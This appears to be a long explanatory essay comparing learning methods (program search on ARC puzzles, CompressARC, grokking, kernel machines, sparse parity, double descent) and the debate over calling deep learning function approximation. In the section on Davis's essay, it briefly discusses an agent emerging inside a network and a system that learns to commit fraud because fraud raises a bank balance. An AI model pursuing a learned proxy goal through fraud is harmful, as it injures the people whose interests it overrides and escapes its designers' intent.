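L(M) + L(D|M)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to write down the data D given the model. *MADIL* (2025), which uses MDL to guide a program search on ARC, uses log₂ 10 bits for each cell of a raw grid. Storing two nine-cell outputs takes about 60 bits, without counting the grids' sizes, while choosing one of 16 two-step programs takes 4. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) applies the same principle to models that describe grids as objects. It adds bits for every cell that a model gets wrong, so a short rule that is nearly correct can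 have a lower total than a longer rule that is fully correct.

This search is a statistical learner in the broad sense because it uses examples to choose a rule for new inputs. It therefore also estimates a function, although it has no weights and minimises no average loss. Two examples are enough because the language allows only 20 programs of one or two steps. People chose the operations, so part of the credit goes to them, much as with Cyc. How a system could invent useful operations itself is a separate question.

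The approach did fairly well on the first set of ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) reports that a brute-force search through rules solved 40% of a private test set. The paper lists the search as trained on "nothing", although the people who wrote its rules drew on what they had already learned. Searches like this quickly become impractical as operations are added to the language. With 100 operations instead of four, there are a trillion six-step programs.

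### Chollet's argument for program synthesis

Program synthesis means automatically finding a program that meets a specification, such as a set of input–output pairs. Chollet argues in *Deep Learning with Python* that general AI will need it. He regards a trained network as a curve drawn through its training data, reliable only near those data. His best example is sorting, which a few lines of Python can do for a list of any length, and a couple of examples are enough to check the code. A network needs a massive number of examples to learn to sort lists of five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs training from scratch for lists of ten.

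Chollet admits that networks are better than programs at some tasks. Someone who tried to write a program to recognise handwritten digits would have to define loops, strokes and centres of mass by hand, and after thousands of lines might reach 90% accuracy. A network would do better with less effort. Chollet therefore wants to combine the two. A network trained on millions of successful searches could suggest which programs to try, as AlphaProof's network suggests steps in a proof.

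Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, likewise expects a mixture. He describes search as precise and easy to check, and fitted approximations as good with noisy data but wasteful of examples and energy. He adds that networks succeeded partly because the chips designed for computer games do many calculations at once. This suits networks much better than today's search algorithms, which mostly work one step at a time. If he is right, networks dominate partly because of the hardware that happened to be available, so their track record is weaker evidence for the strong version.

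Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into the ability to handle new situations. On this definition, a system that needs a hundred thousand hours of practice to learn a skill isn't very intelligent, however skilled it becomes. ARC therefore tests people and machines on puzzles they haven't practised. Chollet reports that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but that their score on the first set of ARC puzzles rose only from 0% to about 10% when they answered without working anything out first.

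Scores jumped in 2024, when systems began to search or train further during the test. Late that year, OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet took this as a sign of real fluid intelligence, but thought o3's approach was closer to cracking a code with a supercomputer than to how a person solves such a puzzle.

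### A network that learns from a single puzzle

Liao and Gu used a neural network to approximate the search for a short program. Their system, CompressARC, starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, with no pretraining on text or other puzzles. It has 76,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The program it looks for is a template with blanks. The template takes a set of random numbers, z, runs them through the network and prints a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. The blanks hold the network's weights and two strings of bits, called seeds. One seed steers z away from pure randomness, and the other corrects any mistakes in the grids the puzzle already shows. The missing grid needs no corrections, because the program may print anything there. Liao and Gu hope that the shortest program that produces the known grids will also fill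 in the unknown one sensibly.

Searching for the best seeds directly would take exponential time. CompressARC uses gradient descent to minimise an estimate of their combined length instead:

loss = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

The first term measures how much the distribution of z, with adjustable averages μ and spreads Σ, differs from standard random noise. This is roughly the information that z carries about the puzzle. The second term measures how low a probability the network assigns to the known grids, and so how many bits it would take to correct its output to match them.

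CompressARC trained for 2,000 steps on each puzzle, which took about 20 minutes per puzzle, and solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. A standard image network trained on the same demonstration pairs solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. Much of the difference probably comes from the design of CompressARC's network. Swapping two colours or rotating all the grids changes its calculations in the same way, so it doesn't have to learn that such changes are harmless. It also has built-in operations for shifting things by one cell and extending them along a line. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to improve this design, so the system benefits indirectly from other puzzles.

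They illustrate the learning with a puzzle in which light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box according to its position. After 50 steps the network drew the lines correctly. After 200 it filled the spaces between them with blobs of colour, and after 350 it put the right colours on the right sides, although its output for the middle was still uncertain. Of the 18 blocks of numbers that make up z, only four still contained information at the end of training. These included the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would explain the rule.

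CompressARC finds short programs only in a limited sense. Its loss counts only the length of the two seeds and treats the length of everything else, including the weights, as constant. The 76,000 weights take up 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each, while four pairs of 20-by-20 grids take up about 11,000 bits uncompressed, so the complete program is far longer than the puzzle. The system is better described as a network with a strong bias towards simple patterns, which its makers designed with the help of MDL.

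CompressARC counts against the strong version even though it is a neural network trained by gradient descent, because it learns from a few grids instead of a large part of the internet. Whether a system is a neural network is therefore a poor guide to how much data it needs.

### A harder set of puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles require longer chains of reasoning and are harder to solve by exhaustive search. *Deep Learning with Python* reports that at reasonable cost o3 scored only in the low double digits on the new puzzles, and that models without test-time reasoning scored practically zero. These scores are for models from early 2025.

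o3 scored 88% on the original puzzles, which is evidence against the view that systems built around trained networks must fail on unfamiliar ones. It also doesn't fit the claim in Chollet's book that a language model is helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. His claim that AI needs program search is harder to judge. He counts a model's written reasoning as a search through possible solutions in ordinary language, and a model that wrote and tested small programs during a puzzle would be doing program synthesis in the usual sense. We can't tell from o3's score how much it did of either.

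ARC scores are also weak evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense unless they come with a full account of the training. The data and computing behind o3 and CompressARC differ so much that their scores don't measure the same thing.

### Programs inside trained networks

A network might also contain a program that nobody explicitly searched for. The clearest evidence comes from small networks whose inner workings researchers have analyzed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trained on 30% of them.

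At first the network memorised the training sums and did badly on the rest. Thousands of training rounds later, it got sharply better at the unseen sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing.

It had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is an angle of 210° and 8 is 240°. Together they make 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3. The network stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle and combines them with the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. It then gives each possible answer c a score of

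cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one would still score 0.998. The network therefore uses several values of k, like clock hands that turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. With the five values that mattered in the main network, equally weighted, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

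The researchers confirmed this by showing that performance collapsed when they removed the key frequencies from the calculation, but removing the others did no harm. They also found that the angle method had developed gradually while the network still seemed to be only memorising.

Chollet says in his book that networks guess the results of additions by interpolating between examples, because a chain of smooth transformations is a poor fit for exact step-by-step rules. This network is also a chain of nearly smooth transformations, yet it learned a rule that works for the whole table. The rule is narrow, though, because the network would have to train again to replace 113 with 200, while a Python programmer only has to change the number in `(a + b) % 113`. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition use a different method,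 and that small changes in design can determine which one they learn.

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss why training might favour programs that generalise. Lucius argues from the number of weight settings that produce the same rule. Suppose a network has five weights, each with 16 possible settings. A rule that depends on exact values for three of them leaves the other two free, so 256 settings produce it. A rule that depends on exact values for all five has only one. A random setting is therefore 256 times as likely to give the simpler rule. Short programs have the same advantage in Solomonoff's sum, because there are more ways to pad them out to a given length. If this argument holds, fitting a large network to data would approximate Solomonoff induction with relatively little computation. The seven-bit experiment by Mingard and colleagues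 is consistent with the first part of the argument, that random weights are more likely to give simpler rules.

Kaarel and Dmitry object that training doesn't choose at random among the settings that fit. Gradient descent moves in small steps that must each reduce the loss, so it can reach a solution only if a path of gradual improvements leads there. Their main example is parity, where simple algebra can find which inputs matter but gradient descent can't. Dmitry adds that a network with some grasp of language and logic might still solve parity indirectly. Lucius accepts the point about training and describes his slides as an oversimplified story. A related objection is that people invent concepts by thinking instead of by gradual adjustment. Lucius replies that a mind built from many small local steps can learn rules for what to think about next, and so end up far from where it began.

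A broader version of the thesis treats deep learning as a kind of program synthesis. Its supporters point out that large networks can express almost any efficiently computable function, and that researchers keep finding reusable parts inside them, such as edge detectors that feed shape detectors, which feed object detectors. They infer that training searches a nearly universal set of programs with a bias toward simple ones. But specialists in program synthesis have long used the term for explicit searches through restricted languages, including brute-force ones, so the new usage is confusing. It's also unclear how much trained networks resemble programs. They may resemble the products of evolution, which are fairly modular and simple but full of tangled connections that no programmer would choose.

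The disagreement over what networks can express is partly about loops. A large enough network can imitate any efficient program on inputs of a fixed size. But a network of fixed depth takes a fixed number of steps, while a sorting program takes more steps for a longer list. A language model can also take more steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, so Chollet's objection applies more to a single pass through the network than to the whole system.

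On the island, the two kinds of learner could need very different amounts of data. Suppose a plant is edible exactly when an odd number of certain answers are "yes", and the robot doesn't know which of the ten questions count. A robot whose language includes parity rules needs only ten tests if it can find ten plants that each have a single "yes", each to a different question, because each result shows whether that question counts. A network trained by gradient descent might still do no better than chance after many more tests. If edibility depended instead on a blend of colour, texture and smell that no short rule captures, the network would probably do better, and the parity robot would find no rule. People dispute whether such differences make them different kinds of machine, but the differences would matter to an owner who relied on the robot to choose food.

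## The dispute over calling deep learning function approximation

In the 2024 essay *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, the programmer Zack M. Davis jokingly renames deep neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators". He also renames reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, "success-antecedent computation boosting". He does this because he thinks words like "neural" and "training" mislead people about deep learning, which he sees as a technique for fitting curves to data.

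### What Davis wanted to correct

An acquaintance had asked Davis under what conditions neural networks count as function approximators, and why this should stay true as they become more capable. The question made no sense to him. A network with more parameters can represent more complicated functions, but it still approximates a function, just as a curve made of straight pieces is still made of straight pieces when there are more of them. (One reader pointed out that transformers, the networks behind language models, aren't made of straight pieces. This doesn't affect Davis's main point.)

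Davis suspects the word "training" makes people imagine a wild animal that might turn on its masters. He accepts that powerful systems nobody can debug may pose grave risks, but he thinks any remedy will require people to be specific about which parts they understand and which they don't.

Davis's main example of a confusion is the worry that a network might fail to adopt its loss function as a goal. He finds this odd, and compares the network to a straight line fitted to points by minimising the squared errors. The line doesn't contain a representation of squared-error minimisation, because "the line is just a line". He can't rule out that a goal-directed agent might emerge inside a network, since functions are very general, but he thinks it more likely that somebody will deliberately build an agent with function approximators as parts, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. The danger would then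 be approximating the wrong function. A system that learned which actions increase a bank balance would learn to commit fraud if fraud increased the balance, even if it generalised exactly as its designers expected.

Davis later reviewed his own essay in plainer words, writing that many readers of LessWrong, the forum where he had posted it, picture deep learning as evolving an animal to do their bidding. The textbook he had been reading, Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning*, presents it as a set of techniques for fitting statistical models. He had taken inspiration from tweets by Charles Foster, who had come to see neural networks as "moldable variants of 'boring' building blocks" from fields such as signal processing and feedback control, rather than as arcane devices. Davis stressed that he wasn't claiming that mathematics is harmless. He then decided he still wasn't getting the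 idea across and told people to read the textbooks instead.

### From a table to a network

Davis's best case for the plain description is a program by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, who in 2013 got a computer to learn Atari games from the pixels on the screen. They built on an older method, Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the points that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each move, it corrects the estimate:

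Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here r is the number of points just scored, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number γ discounts later points, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate was 2.0, the move scored nothing, and the best estimate in the new situation is 3.0. With γ = 0.9, the move now looks worth 2.7, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises a tenth of the way there, to 2.07.

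The original method stores these estimates in a table with a row for each situation. Davis describes a situation in the game Pong with six numbers, which give the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. If the program rounded each number to one of 100 values, the table would need 10^12 rows. Visiting each row once at 60 frames a second would take more than 500 years. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, so that experience in one situation also changed the estimates for similar ones.

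Davis contrasts "we swapped out a table for a function approximator" with "deep learning is like evolving brains". The first description is clearly better because it explains why the program no longer has to visit every situation, as it did with a table, which has no useful estimate for situations the program hasn't visited. The description would be much less informative if the alternative were another function approximator. A linear formula in the six numbers would also give an estimate for every situation, and so would copying the estimate from the nearest situation already visited. Knowing that these two methods and a neural network are all function approximators doesn't tell us which of them could learn to play Pong.

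### Gwern's reply and other objections

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the essay repeated an old fallacy based on the word "just". When somebody says a language model is "just" predicting the next word, Gwern argued, you learn more about the power of prediction than about the model's limits. He compared saying that a line is just a line to saying that a tiger is just a set of atoms. He also offered a parody in which a general AI, suitably encoded, is just a position in the decimal expansion of π and must therefore be harmless, because a position is only a whole number. He concluded that an assertion is meaningless if it applies to everything.

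Gwern also disputed the claim about lines, arguing that data points can stand for anything, including algorithms, so a line or a point in a suitable space could represent squared-error minimisation. Large language models can already write new optimisation programs after seeing a few examples, so something inside them must represent such algorithms.

Davis answered that he wouldn't have expected Gwern to get anything out of the post. He said that some graduate students already know the mathematics and should think more about what its power implies for humanity, but that he was better placed to help the many forum readers who had practice in discussing humanity's future but hadn't read the textbooks. He added that the essay looked like an attempt to play down AI only if people placed every opinion on a single scale from "scary and mysterious" to "not scary and not mysterious". This is a fair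 defence of writing the essay, but it doesn't answer Gwern's logical point, because a description can be new to some readers and still leave open what the machine will do.

Another reader objected that "function approximator" hides how the machine computes the function. He suggested "approximative function calculator" instead, to stress that an internal process with limited resources turns inputs into outputs. In chess, looking ahead is so useful that a good calculator probably does it in some form. Training, which is itself a search, might therefore produce a calculator that searches. Davis had conceded that functions are too general to rule out agents, which allows for this possibility but also means that anyone worried about it can't take reassurance from the label. A third reader argued that the label matters only if it comes with an argument that function approximators can't, or probably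 won't, behave dangerously.

In Davis's later dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a pessimist raises a similar objection, asking what program the gradient updates are building inside the network. The optimist answers uncomfortably that people are working on that. The pessimist also explains why a good fit doesn't settle the matter. If you try programs in order of length until one does modular arithmetic correctly for every number up to 10^100, that program will probably work for larger numbers too. But a vast number of other programs are correct up to 10^100 and wrong beyond it, so the program you find depends on how you search as well as on the data.

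The optimist replies that engineers can supply billions of examples, which constrain a network far more tightly than reproductive success constrained human evolution. This argument is strong for situations similar to the examples. In other situations, its strength depends on the network's inductive bias, which the name "function approximator" doesn't specify.

### When a difference matters

Foster meant "boring" as praise for building blocks that engineers understand well. Gwern complains that describing deep learning as function approximation is boring in a less flattering sense, because the description is true of so many systems that it helps predict almost nothing about any one of them.

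Whether they are right depends on which systems we compare. A difference between two systems is substantive if it would matter to someone like the island robot's owner, because it changes the data or computation the systems need, how they handle new inputs, or what people can inspect and control.

By this test, replacing the Atari table with a network made a substantive difference, and Davis correctly identified it. The test is harder to apply when two learning methods have been proved mathematically equivalent, as some neural networks and kernel machines, a much older method, have been.

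### Networks as kernel machines

A kernel machine compares a new input x with the training examples x₁, x₂ and so on:

y = g( Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b )

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. The numbers aᵢ and b come from training, and g is an optional final adjustment. Suppose the island robot sets aᵢ to +1 for each tested plant that is edible and −1 for each that is poisonous. It sets b to zero and K to 1/2^d, where d is the number of questions on which two plants differ. A new plant differs by one answer from an edible plant, by two from a poisonous one, and by three from another poisonous one. The sum is 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, which is above zero, so the robot predicts that the plant is edible.

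A neural network also has a kernel, although nobody programs it in explicitly. Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes that shows how much the output for x would change if each weight changed slightly. The tangent kernel multiplies the lists for two inputs entry by entry and adds up the results:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If the tangent kernel for two inputs x and x′ is large, a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises it for x. For the one-weight model f(x) = wx, the kernel is xx′, which never changes because it doesn't depend on w. For the two-layer model f(x) = w₁w₂x, the kernel is (w₁² + w₂²)xx′, which usually changes as the weights change.

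In a very wide network, each weight may need to move only slightly to fit the data. Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that as the width goes to infinity, the network's kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs, approaches a definite limit and stays constant throughout training. An infinitely wide network of this kind is therefore a kernel machine, and its designers fixed its measure of similarity when they chose the architecture.

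Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extended the comparison to networks of ordinary width. He assumed that training takes extremely small steps. The output y for an input x then changes at the rate

dy/dt = −Σ L′ᵢ · Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at that moment and L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for example i. Each example moves the output for x by an amount that depends on how wrong the network still is about that example and how similar it is to x. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output. Domingos calls the total of Kₜ along the way the path kernel, and takes aᵢ to be an average of −L′ᵢ. The starting network supplies b, and the result has the same form as a kernel machine.

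Domingos concludes from this that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, which he thinks makes networks much easier to interpret. He also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations of its data, since in his view it only selects among features that the network's formula already provides.

But he acknowledges in a remark after the proof that his aᵢ and b depend on x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are the same for every new input. This makes the equivalence much weaker than the title suggests, because almost any function has this form if the aᵢ may vary with x. Given any training example x₁ with some similarity to x, we can get f(x) by setting a₁ to (f(x) − b)/K(x, x₁) and the other aᵢ to zero. The interesting part of the theorem is therefore its account of where the aᵢ come from, which could help people trace an output back to particular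 examples.

An engineer also can't use the theorem to work out how much data a network will need. The path kernel depends on the path the weights took during training, so nobody can calculate it beforehand. A fixed kernel is set before anyone sees the labels, which is a serious handicap on some problems.

### Three relevant bits in a hundred

Suppose the robot's questionnaire has 100 questions instead of ten, and a plant is edible exactly when an odd number of the answers to three particular questions are "yes". The other 97 answers are irrelevant. Researchers call this a sparse parity problem. There are 161,700 ways to choose three questions from 100, so the robot needs about 17.3 bits of information to identify the right rule. Each test supplies at most one bit, so the robot needs at least 18 tests to be sure of identifying it.

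It doesn't need many more than that. A wrong rule agrees with the label of a random plant half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. After 24 examples, the expected number of wrong rules left is 161,699/2^24, or just under 0.01, so a computer that checks every rule against them will find the right one about 99% of the time.

A fixed kernel does far worse. After m tests, the machine's output is a weighted sum of m similarity functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₘ). The labels affect the weights but not the functions. Any two of the 161,700 rules agree on exactly half of all possible plants, so the rules are uncorrelated. They point in 161,700 perpendicular directions, while the machine can reach only a space of m dimensions. Averaged over all the rules, the machine can therefore explain at most m/161,700 of the variation in the verdicts, which is 0.015% with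 24 tests. To explain half of the variation, the robot would have to test at least 80,850 plants.

This limit concerns squared error, and in principle it might not apply to a machine that only had to get the sign right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a related limit. If a fixed kernel has too few features and its weights aren't very large, it can't fit every sparse parity, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

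For two relevant bits, they cite results that directly compare the amounts of data needed. When the input has n bits, learning with the tangent kernel takes on the order of n² examples. In 2022 Matus Telgarsky proved that about n are enough if the network's training moves beyond the fixed-kernel regime. Ignoring constants, a 100-bit input would take 10,000 examples with the tangent kernel and 100 with Telgarsky's result. But his proof requires a network of about n^n units, which nobody could build for 100 bits.

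Barak and colleagues also trained small networks on sparse parities, with two to four relevant bits among 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 main configurations, including networks with only ten hidden units and some with a single unit whose response is a wave. For every problem and configuration, they found a learning rate at which at least 20% of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers and the narrowest standard networks also succeeded, but needed larger batches of examples.

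During these runs the error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. The researchers saw no early success in a million trials, whereas a network trying rules at random would sometimes have found the right one almost at once. They traced the improvement to the slopes at the start of training, which can differ slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. The difference is too small to affect the error at first, but over many steps it enlarges the weights on the relevant bits. In effect, the network changes its measure of similarity, so that it treats plants with the same three important answers as similar.

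The table compares methods for the problem with three relevant bits in a hundred.

| Method | Examples needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every rule | about 24 | up to 161,700 rules to check |
| Gaussian elimination | a little over 100 | about a million steps |
| Fixed kernel | about 80,850 to explain half of the variation | a system of 80,850 equations |
| Network trained by gradient descent | no exact figure | roughly a power of the input length, with a larger exponent for more relevant bits |

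Gaussian elimination treats each label as an equation in which only odd and even matter, and solves the equations together. All four methods use examples to choose a rule for new inputs, so all are function approximators and statistical learners. That description leaves out how many plants each method needs, and one could need more than 3,000 times as many as another.

### What the commenters said about parity

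A commenter on Davis's essay used parity to argue that statistical theory can't explain deep learning. He said networks had learned protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, even though it looks hopelessly complicated. But they supposedly fail on sparse parity with a little noise, which a tiny circuit can solve. He asked what notion of simplicity could make the first problem simple and the second complicated.

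He was right about the circuit, but he overstated the difficulty. He wrote that learning sparse parity probably takes exponential computation and networks of exponential size. The accepted conjecture is that with noisy labels, the computation grows as n^k, up to a constant factor in the exponent, where n is the total number of bits and k is the number of relevant ones. This is exponential in k, but the commenter had specified a small, fixed subset. With three relevant bits out of a hundred, n^k is only a million. Barak and colleagues trained networks that were far from exponential in size, and these still learned when some labels were deliberately made wrong.

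Noise rules out Gaussian elimination, because a single false equation can spoil the solution. A computer can still check every rule. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the true rule will match about 90 of 100 examples. The chance that any of the 161,699 wrong rules matches 80 or more is below one in 10,000.

Davis replied that sparse parity may be harder than it sounds, because every bit of noise inverts the answer, and that protein folding may be easier than it sounds, because evolution solved it. The point about noise misses the main difficulty, which exists even without noise. A rule with two of the three right bits agrees with the labels exactly half the time, the same as a rule with none. A method that improves its guess gradually therefore gets very little guidance until it is nearly finished. Davis came closer when he added that a small circuit can be hard to find among many others.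 He conceded that the function approximation view leads people to ask how simple the function is, which isn't quite the right question.

Another commenter thought that networks struggle because they can't choose which inputs to test. Choosing inputs does help a great deal, as it did for the robot that looked for plants with a single "yes". But it isn't necessary for sparse parity, which the networks in these experiments learned from random strings. It might matter more when every bit is relevant, as in the experiment where networks failed to learn parity from a subset of cases, and computation on the scale of n^k is infeasible.

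The commenter's underlying question is still a good one. Neither circuit size nor the name "function approximator" predicts which functions a network will learn easily. Any theory that did would have to include the training method as well as the function.

### What the textbooks led people to expect

Davis writes in his essay that it wasn't obvious in advance that networks would work, a historical claim that supports his critics more than him. Anyone who knew only that a network was a flexible function approximator would have expected it to fail when it had more parameters than examples, because it could fit the examples perfectly and produce nonsense everywhere else.

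Experts did make that prediction. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers on the parity paper, recalls in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that in 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat called the neural networks of the time largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception. They thought engineers would have to build in the important properties by hand, because of the trade-off between bias and variance. A small hypothesis class may contain no good rule, which statisticians call bias (in a different sense from inductive bias). A large class takes more data to narrow down, so the chosen rule varies more from sample to sample, which they call variance. On this view, the best size should lie somewhere in between, and a network with millions of parameters should be well past it.

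In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised all the labels. The same kind of network did well on new pictures when it was trained with real labels. Learning theories based on the size of the hypothesis class couldn't explain that success, because the class was the same in both cases.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a related pattern called double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as expected from textbooks. The error peaks near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit all the training data, then falls again.

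The pattern also occurs in models much simpler than networks. Suppose the robot learns to predict a plant's toxicity from a weighted sum of sensor readings. It has tested two plants, with toxicities of 1 and 2. Sensor A read 1.1 and 2.0 for them, and sensor B read 1.0 and 1.9. The robot then encounters a third plant, with a toxicity of 1.5, for which A reads 1.4 and B reads 1.6.

With no sensors, the robot can only guess. With sensor A alone, its best weight is 0.98, and it predicts 1.37. With both sensors, only one pair of weights fits the two tested plants exactly, −1.11 for A and 2.22 for B. With them it predicts 2.0. The robot has used large weights of opposite sign to reproduce errors of 0.1, and its prediction is worse than with sensor A alone.

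If the robot had 100 sensors with errors of about the same size, infinitely many sets of weights would fit both plants exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives each sensor a weight of about 0.01. The sensors' errors then largely cancel out, and the prediction is typically off by about 0.01. This model with 100 parameters predicts best of all, although the model with two parameters also fits its training data exactly.

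Barak doesn't base his argument on this pattern. He points out that the datasets for very large language models are larger than the models themselves, so these models don't have more parameters than examples. He thinks deep learning uses the equations and code of statistics to describe a "radically different process", more like teaching mathematics to a student. Fitting a mixture of two data sources is usually harder than fitting each one separately, but a student who practises algebra as well as calculus doesn't get worse at calculus, and large networks likewise tend to benefit from varied data.

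Barak's best evidence is an experiment in which he and colleagues joined the early layers of a network trained on images without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels. The combined network worked nearly as well as the originals, which suggests that different losses had led to similar internal representations. The comparison with a student is looser, since Barak doesn't define a skill and says the metaphor is hardly perfect. But if the same representation is useful for many tasks, that affects how much data each new task needs, which is a substantive difference.

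### "Not so mysterious or different"

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that people misunderstand which features of deep learning are new. He traces double descent back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, and notes that Belkin's own paper also found it in random forests, which are collections of decision trees. He reproduces it with a linear model, and repeats Zhang's experiment with partly wrong labels using a Gaussian process, a kernel-based Bayesian method.

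His explanation is what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple rules in a learner that can express almost anything. His running example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ and γ is greater than 1. Given points on a straight line, even a polynomial of order 150 chooses the line, because higher powers cost more and aren't needed. Given pure noise, it uses the higher powers to fit the noise exactly. It behaves just like Zhang's networks, so if their behaviour requires a new theory of generalisation, the polynomial's does too.

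This also corrects an argument made by a commenter on Davis's essay. He claimed that networks work because of built-in regularisation, meaning features of training that discourage complicated fits, and that error doesn't really fall again in very large models. He wrote that a polynomial with seven billion parameters would give terrible results. He was right that a huge polynomial would do badly if the fitting method didn't favour suitable solutions. But his example doesn't show that size is the problem, because a polynomial that large can do well with the right penalty, and in the sensor example error falls a second time without any added penalty.

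Wilson points out that mathematicians have long had theorems that fit these cases. One of them states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where n is the number of examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the learned rule. Take 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. A rule with a 1,000-bit description can do at most about 8 percentage points worse on new data than in training. A rule that reproduces 50,000 random yes/no labels needs about 50,000 bits, and the margin is then 59 points, which is no guarantee at all when tossing a coin is wrong only half the time. The formula contains neither the number of parameters nor the size of the hypothesis class. A large network can therefore have a useful guarantee if its trained weights compress well.

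The commenter who raised parity had claimed that every published guarantee of this kind is useless in practice. Wilson cites a counterexample from Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters is wrong on at most 16.6% of new pictures in a standard test with ten categories. Random guessing would be wrong on 90%. Still, researchers have to train and compress a network before calculating its guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict which problems a network will learn. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks seem to prefer simpler solutions.

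He says the main difference between networks and other methods is representation learning. Most older methods learn weights for features that somebody chose beforehand, while a network also learns the features. For example, two photographs of faces turned at nearly the same angle may differ in almost every pixel. A network trained to predict the angle can learn to treat them as similar, and can then be right about a face at 60° after seeing only quite different angles. A fixed comparison of pixels would need many examples close to 60°.

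This conflicts with Domingos's suggestion that networks only select among predefined features. The parity results favour Wilson, at least on the practical question. Even if we describe training as selection, the network selects features using the labels, which a fixed kernel can't do, and this can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

None of this gives much support to the strong version of the requirement. Wilson notes that other methods, including kernel machines with adjustable kernels, can also learn their own measure of similarity, although networks do so relatively efficiently for reasons that nobody fully understands. Gradient descent may not be essential to generalisation either. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a set fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This kind of search would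 take far too long for a large system. For problems like those in the experiments, the main advantage of gradient descent is that it saves computation.

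## Forecasts that general AI will need a new kind of learner

Many people who doubt that language models will lead to general AI still expect it to learn from data, but with a different algorithm. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made an unusually detailed forecast of this kind in a 2025 essay, "Foom and Doom 1". He thinks general AI will use something like the human brain's learning algorithm, which nobody has discovered yet. He expects this approach to go from looking irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years.

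### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, that all run more or less the same learning algorithm and start from random settings. Dozens of theories about what the layers do contradict each other, and no simulation based on them has much practical use. Yet people with essentially the same brain invented farming, science and rockets, none of which mattered on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that engineers have missed at least one very powerful learning algorithm. He also thinks it is fairly simple, because its description has to fit in the human genome.

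Byrnes thinks language models lack this algorithm because they get nearly all their power from imitating text. If people in the training text tend to say X in situation Y, training makes the model more likely to say X there too. He contrasts this with an example in which Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. She notices that she is confused and asks what he means, rather than starting to repeat it. She may also learn to predict what Bob would say, which Byrnes considers useful, but she can predict a remark without adopting it.

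Byrnes's other example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created although they had grown up without a grammatical language. He argues that a language model trained on text without any grammar would never produce grammatical sentences. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the children had things to talk about and people to talk to, while the model would have only the text. The example still shows that people can do more with language than copy it. Byrnes thinks AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, is a better model for brain-like AI than a chatbot.

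Developers also train language models on problems with checkable answers, which goes beyond imitation. Byrnes knows this and still believes that no such addition will turn them into general AI, but he says he won't argue for that belief in the essay. His forecast depends on it, so readers have to judge the belief from other evidence.

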